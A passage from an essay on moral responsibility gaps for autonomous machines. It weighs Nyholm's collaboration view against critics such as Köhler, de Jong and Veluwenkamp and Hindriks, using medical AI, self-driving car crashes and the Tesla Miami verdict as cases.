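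The difference could matter a great deal at work. Nyholm and Danaher had argued in 2021 that automation creates achievement gaps, in which people lose opportunities to accomplish things in their jobs. On their account, an achievement is greater when the result is valuable, when the worker played a real part in causing it and when it took effort or sacrifice. Whether she acted voluntarily also matters. Automation tends to weaken all of these except voluntariness. An Amazon warehouse worker who follows a route that an algorithm has planned has little room for creativity or foresight. If she can still be blamed for mistakes, she may bear most of the risk of criticism and have few chances to earn praise.

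Scripter (2024) replies in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* that losing some opportunities for achievement does not show that there will be fewer overall. Automation would have to remove more opportunities than it creates, and he thinks Nyholm and Danaher have not shown that it will. He agrees that it is bad for workers to become subservient to AI, but says this is better described as a lack of autonomy. These are good objections to a general prediction about work, but they have little bearing on the 2016 match, since new achievements elsewhere would not settle who deserved credit for beating Lee.

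### Taking responsibility in medicine

Nyholm's clearest departure from his 2017 position concerns doctors. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby 2023) describes a radiologist who thinks that a patient's tumour may be malignant. A diagnostic program classifies it as benign with high confidence. Without the program, the radiologist would have trusted his own judgement, but the program is more accurate than he is, and perhaps he has disagreed with it before and been wrong. He therefore accepts its result and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies.

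Lang and colleagues think that his supervising the program or collaborating with it may justify holding him responsible for part of what happened, but not for all of it. If he and the program reached the decision together, that seems to be a reason *not* to give him all the blame. They quote the Defense Science Board's remark about supervision, which Nyholm had used in 2017 to support his own view, as an example of a type of argument that they say fails to close the gap.

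They propose that the people involved should voluntarily share the remaining responsibility. Doctors and hospitals would explain the program's recommendations to patients as well as they can and answer for the harm it causes. Its developers would try to anticipate its errors and keep them from recurring. The radiologist might tell the patient's family that he relied on a tool that is rarely wrong, that this led to grave harm, and that he is sorry to have failed in his duty as a doctor. The hospital might help cover the family's losses.

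Lang and colleagues think that refusing to do this would be wrong, even though nobody would be blameworthy for refusing. They borrow the term "forced supererogation" from the philosopher Shlomo Cohen. A supererogatory act goes beyond duty, and normally a person may decline it without doing anything wrong. Doctors and developers don't have that option here, because they chose to use a program that they knew would sometimes make mistakes nobody could explain.

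This choice resembles that of the man with the randomising device, whom Nyholm held responsible for the harm it did. The difference is presumably that the radiologist had a good reason to take the risk, since following the program should save more patients than ignoring it. But the proposal also relies on people volunteering to take responsibility after something has gone badly wrong, which is when Nyholm expects them to be least willing. A doctor may fear that an apology will lead to a lawsuit. Lang and colleagues answer that a more accurate program should mean fewer errors, and so less liability overall. That may reassure a hospital, but it is less comforting to a doctor facing a bereaved family.

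They limit their proposal to medicine and say that it may be less plausible for self-driving cars, so Nyholm has not withdrawn what he said about the cases he discussed in 2017. He still holds that supervisors can be responsible for what machines do, although he now regards his earlier solution as an idealisation. More importantly, he now accepts that a gap can remain even when a competent person is watching the machine and is free to overrule it. His earlier comparisons involved adults supervising children, and an adult usually knows better than the child, whereas the radiologist has good reason to think that the program knows better than he does.

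## Where Nyholm's critics part from him

Nyholm's critics mostly accept that people are responsible for much of what machines do. The philosopher Sebastian Köhler even agrees with Nyholm's verdicts about self-driving cars, but rejects his reason for them.

### Partner or tool

In a 2020 reply, Köhler grants that self-driving cars and military robots act under supervision, and that the humans are responsible in Nyholm's car cases and in the bank robbery. But he denies that a human and a car do anything *together*.

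Two strangers who happen to walk side by side are not taking a walk together. Philosophers generally explain the difference by saying that people who act together share an intention, though they disagree about what this involves. On Margaret Gilbert's account, people who share an intention have obligations to each other, so a machine that is not a moral agent cannot take part. John Searle treats shared intentions as a basic biological phenomenon, which also excludes machines. Köhler thinks Michael Bratman's account gives Nyholm his best chance. On this account, Anna and Ben share an intention to do something if:

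1. Anna and Ben each intend that they do it.
2. Each intends that they do it because they both have that intention, and by means of plans that fit together.
3. They both know all this, and know that the other knows it.

A machine might be able to meet these conditions, but a self-driving car doesn't need to. The passenger can intend to use the car to get home, and it will get her there even if its only goal is to reach the address she gave it.

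Nyholm has said elsewhere that he means hierarchical collaboration, in which one party has authority over the other. Köhler replies that this does not help. In Scott Shapiro's extension of Bratman's theory to hierarchies, the subordinate fits his plans to his superior's orders, but the two must still intend to act together.

Nyholm could answer that he never meant anything so demanding. On his test, the parent and child rake the leaves together because the raking serves the parent's goal, even if the child does not think of it as a joint project. This is a reasonable use of "together", but it makes the collaboration less important to his argument. The parent is responsible because she set the task and supervises it, and a police officer who sends a dog to look for drugs is responsible for the same reason.

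Köhler thinks the dog is the better comparison. People already have rules about using animals as tools. A trainer who sells an attack dog must train it properly, make sure the buyer can control it and warn him of the risks. The buyer must keep it from hurting bystanders. Whoever neglects these duties is responsible if the dog bites someone. Köhler adds that if a dog and a randomising machine each have a 5% chance of injuring a bystander, it makes no moral difference which one someone uses. He expects stricter rules for AI than for dogs, because designers have more control over a machine's behaviour than trainers have over a dog's.

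Nyholm's verdicts stay the same under this change. The driver in the Tesla case is responsible as the user of a tool, and the company in the Google case is responsible as the maker of one. In the bank case, the adult is using the child. Köhler also points out that people would ask Nyholm's five questions after an accident with any tool.

The two accounts differ when everyone has been careful. Nyholm's principle is that the people who start and manage a collaboration are responsible for what their partner does, and it sets no condition on how much care they took. On Köhler's account, a company that tested its car thoroughly and sold it with only a small remaining risk may not be responsible for a crash. The bank robbery example cannot settle this, because the adult is already doing something wrong. A better test would be a parent who supervises the raking sensibly but cannot stop a sudden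 swing of the rake from injuring a neighbour. Most people would probably call that an accident, which favours Köhler.

His objection is also strongest against the machines he had in mind. An AI agent that draws up a plan with its user, and changes its part when she changes hers, comes closer to meeting Bratman's conditions than a car does. But even if the agent met those conditions, the user would still have to take care.

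### Several people, several answers

Roos de Jong, who also replied to Nyholm in 2020, accepts that autonomous cars do not act independently of human beings, but argues that one person may be able to stop the car, another to update it, and a third may be in the best position to watch it. For example, a car might crash on the way to the grocery store after the passenger chose the destination and a programmer determined the route. Each was collaborating with the car but not with the other person. They had different goals, and neither was in charge of the other.

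This makes the problem of many hands worse, because the contributors may not belong to the same organisation. One company can assemble a car from parts and software that several others developed. De Jong thinks investigators may be unable to find out who was responsible for what, and that even if they succeed, many small amounts of blame may not add up to an amount that matches the harm.

One solution would be to decide in advance that a particular person or company will answer for everything the machine does. Military law has a similar doctrine, command responsibility, under which commanders can be liable for crimes their troops commit. Danaher considered this as a way of closing the retribution gap and had three doubts:

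- A strict rule could punish someone more than he deserves, because the crash may have been almost impossible to anticipate.
- It could discourage companies from developing useful machines.
- It is hard to apply to a scattered network of suppliers with no clear chain of command.

De Jong relies on the first and last of these. By 2015, Volvo, Google and Mercedes had nevertheless announced that they would accept full responsibility if one of their autonomous cars caused a collision. Such a promise establishes who will compensate victims, but it cannot show that anyone at the company did something wrong.

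Nyholm has largely conceded the practical point. In his 2024 chapter for Placani and Broadhead's *Risk and Responsibility in Context*, he credits de Jong with developing a worry that he himself had only noted in 2017. He now thinks his solution shows how to fill responsibility gaps in theory but may be hard to apply to real cases. He says the same about meaningful human control, since a machine might track the reasons of one group while only another group understands how it works, and the two groups might refuse to share responsibility.

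Nyholm can still reply that people can be to blame even when it is difficult to divide the blame among them. His chapter mentions the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Belgium in 1987 because of a lax safety culture. It was unclear whether any individual could be held responsible, but the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that the company itself could be. This argument is useful when all the contributors work for one company, but less so when they work for several.

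A recent case shows both the extent and the limits of such a division. In April 2019, a man in Key Largo, Florida, was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. It killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026), citing Electrek, reported that a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible in August 2025. The jury awarded about $43 million in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

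The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports the appeal, listed it as pending in July 2026. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict, or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensation.

The jury divided the fault between two parties who were not on the same team, which de Jong considers difficult. But it treated Tesla as a single party, so it did not determine which of Tesla's engineers or managers was at fault. Its percentages do not settle the moral question either. A jury needs shares that add up to 100 because it has to decide who pays what, but moral responsibility does not have to be divided that way. If two people plan a murder together, each can be fully to blame for it.

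The punitive damages also show that a share of the fault doesn't measure how much punishment someone deserves. Someone who played the smaller part in causing a death may still have behaved badly enough to deserve punishment. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), a statement from a group supporting the company, objects to the damages because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. Whether Tesla behaved badly enough to deserve punishment is one of the questions before the appeals court.

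De Jong's two difficulties therefore need different answers. If a full account of what everyone did would show who was to blame, investigators lack information, and better records would help. If the account showed only trivial faults that together caused a death, more evidence would not reveal anyone whose fault was in proportion to the harm. Danaher's argument depends on cases of the second kind. The Miami verdict is not one of them, because the jury thought both the driver and the company were seriously at fault.

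### Whether anyone is really watching

Nyholm's account also depends on supervisors being able to do their job. Matthias had argued that this is sometimes impossible, because a machine may have information that its supervisor lacks, work too quickly for her, or deal with too many variables at once. In other cases, supervision would be possible but too expensive.

On Nyholm's account, a supervisor does not have to follow every decision the machine makes, as long as she can step in and stop it. De Jong suspects that Matthias would accept this but deny that stopping a machine is always a realistic option. If a city relies on an automated system to control its traffic, for example, switching the system off could be dangerous too.

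In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. A safety driver was in the car to take over if necessary. Nyholm uses the case to show that the answers to his questions can be different people. The engineers and the company understood the software and could update it, but the safety driver was in the best position to watch the car and stop it. He adds that there is some dispute about whether the driver was paying enough attention.

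A supervisor's inattention does not by itself create a responsibility gap. The driver in Key Largo could have left his phone on the floor, so he is to blame for not watching the road, much as the driver with epilepsy is to blame for driving. The harder case is a driver who tries to pay attention and fails, as Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin expected almost everyone would.

The company can make it worse. In 2016, Tesla said its customers were always in control, but that same year it released a video of a car driving itself. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* quotes the video's message that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons." The footage later turned out to be staged. A company that tells people they have nothing to do in the driver's seat is partly responsible if they believe it.

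This part of the dispute is largely empirical, since it depends on how much warning a supervisor gets and how often people who are trying to pay attention act in time. If a driver gets half a second of warning, the legal duty to supervise the car only determines whom to blame. The company may still be supervising its cars meaningfully, because it can collect reports of near misses and change the software before anyone dies, but this doesn't help with a mistake it has never seen before.

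One way to avoid the problem is to look for control before the machine starts. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that Sparrow's commander is responsible even if he could do nothing once the weapon was in the air, because he had control when he chose to activate it and could foresee that it might make mistakes.

This is a good answer for a weapon known to be dangerous, but if it applied to every machine, it would blame people who are not at fault. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* gives the example of a driver whose wheel comes off. She chose to start the car, and everyone knows that cars sometimes break down. But if she drove responsibly, had the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen this failure, she is not to blame for the damage. Starting a machine makes someone blameworthy only if the risk was too high or the precautions were too weak.

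### When everyone took care

If a self-driving car kills someone even though the risk was low and the precautions were good, Köhler would call the death an accident. Nobody is responsible, and nobody ought to be, so there is no gap. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, go further and argue that responsibility gaps do not exist. On their view, either a harm is blameless or the blame belongs to someone involved earlier, such as a designer, manufacturer or regulator.

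Like the driver with epilepsy, a drunk driver who cannot brake in time is to blame in this indirect way because of what he did earlier. Someone other than the driver can also be to blame, such as a saboteur who cut the brakes. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks later use this point in *Artificial agents* (2024) to answer the fear that companies could use their machines to escape blame. They reply that a company is to blame for setting up a machine for that purpose.

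Some of Nyholm's critics argue that the idea of a responsibility gap contradicts itself, because in such a gap blame is fitting but there is no one to blame. If blame is fitting, they argue, there is a reason to blame someone. Nobody can have a reason to do the impossible, so it must be possible to blame someone, which means there is someone to blame.

The argument is valid, but it works only against a strong definition of a responsibility gap, on which blame really is fitting. On the more common definition, it only *seems* that someone should be held responsible, and blame can seem fitting when it is not. The argument does not affect Danaher's retribution gap, which concerns a desire for retribution, because people often want things they cannot have. It therefore does not refute de Jong's point that this desire may remain after everyone involved has been identified, though de Jong takes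 no position on whether the desire is justified.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think blame seems fitting in these cases because Sparrow and Himmelreich make the wrong comparison, between the machine and a human who did the same thing. In Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's view, a machine that is not a moral agent is more like a young child, and people do not think blame is missing when a young child does something terrible.

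But when a child causes harm, people usually ask where the parents were. The comparison with children removes the reason to look for a guilty machine, but it doesn't answer Nyholm's question about the supervisors.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reframe that question in terms of control gaps. Someone has a control gap when their actual control falls short of the moral control they ought to have, where moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A drunk driver has such a gap and puts everyone on the road at unacceptable risk, even if he gets home without hitting anyone. If a sober, careful driver hits someone because the sun was in her eyes, that is an accident. Machines may not have moral control, but their makers can be required to build them to behave as if they did. Designers, manufacturers and regulators have a duty to close control gaps before anyone gets hurt,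 and the acceptable level of risk may be lower for a machine than for a person.

The idea of a control gap deals with much of what is disturbing about Sparrow's aircraft. A weapon that cannot respond properly to a surrender has a control gap, and the people who sent it into battle are to blame if they knew or should have known about it. But if a weapon makes this mistake so rarely that the risk is acceptable, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would have to call the deaths a blameless accident. Sparrow would not accept this, because he thinks someone must be able to answer for them.

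The disagreement is about what people owe to victims. If they owe victims only reasonable care beforehand, and an explanation and compensation afterwards, they can provide all of this even when no one is to blame. If victims are also entitled to someone they can justifiably resent, these things are not enough. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* asks how people harmed by AI can make sense of what happened to them, and gives an important role to reactive attitudes such as resentment and indignation. But victims' resentment, however strong, cannot show that anyone deserves it.

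Some philosophers want to replace the concept of a responsibility gap. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks the real challenge is an abundance of responsibility. Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, calls the present concept defective and proposes splitting it in two. In an epistemic responsibility gap, it is hard to identify who is to blame. In a control misalignment, the wrong people have control, or the right people have too little of it.

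The terms "epistemic gap" and "misaligned control" fit much of the dispute with Nyholm. The difficulty de Jong describes in tracing a crash to particular people is an epistemic gap, and so are many of the cases in Nyholm's 2024 classification. A safety driver who has no time to react is a case of misaligned control. Neither term covers the case of a family that knows exactly what happened, accepts that everyone was careful, and still wants someone to be punished.
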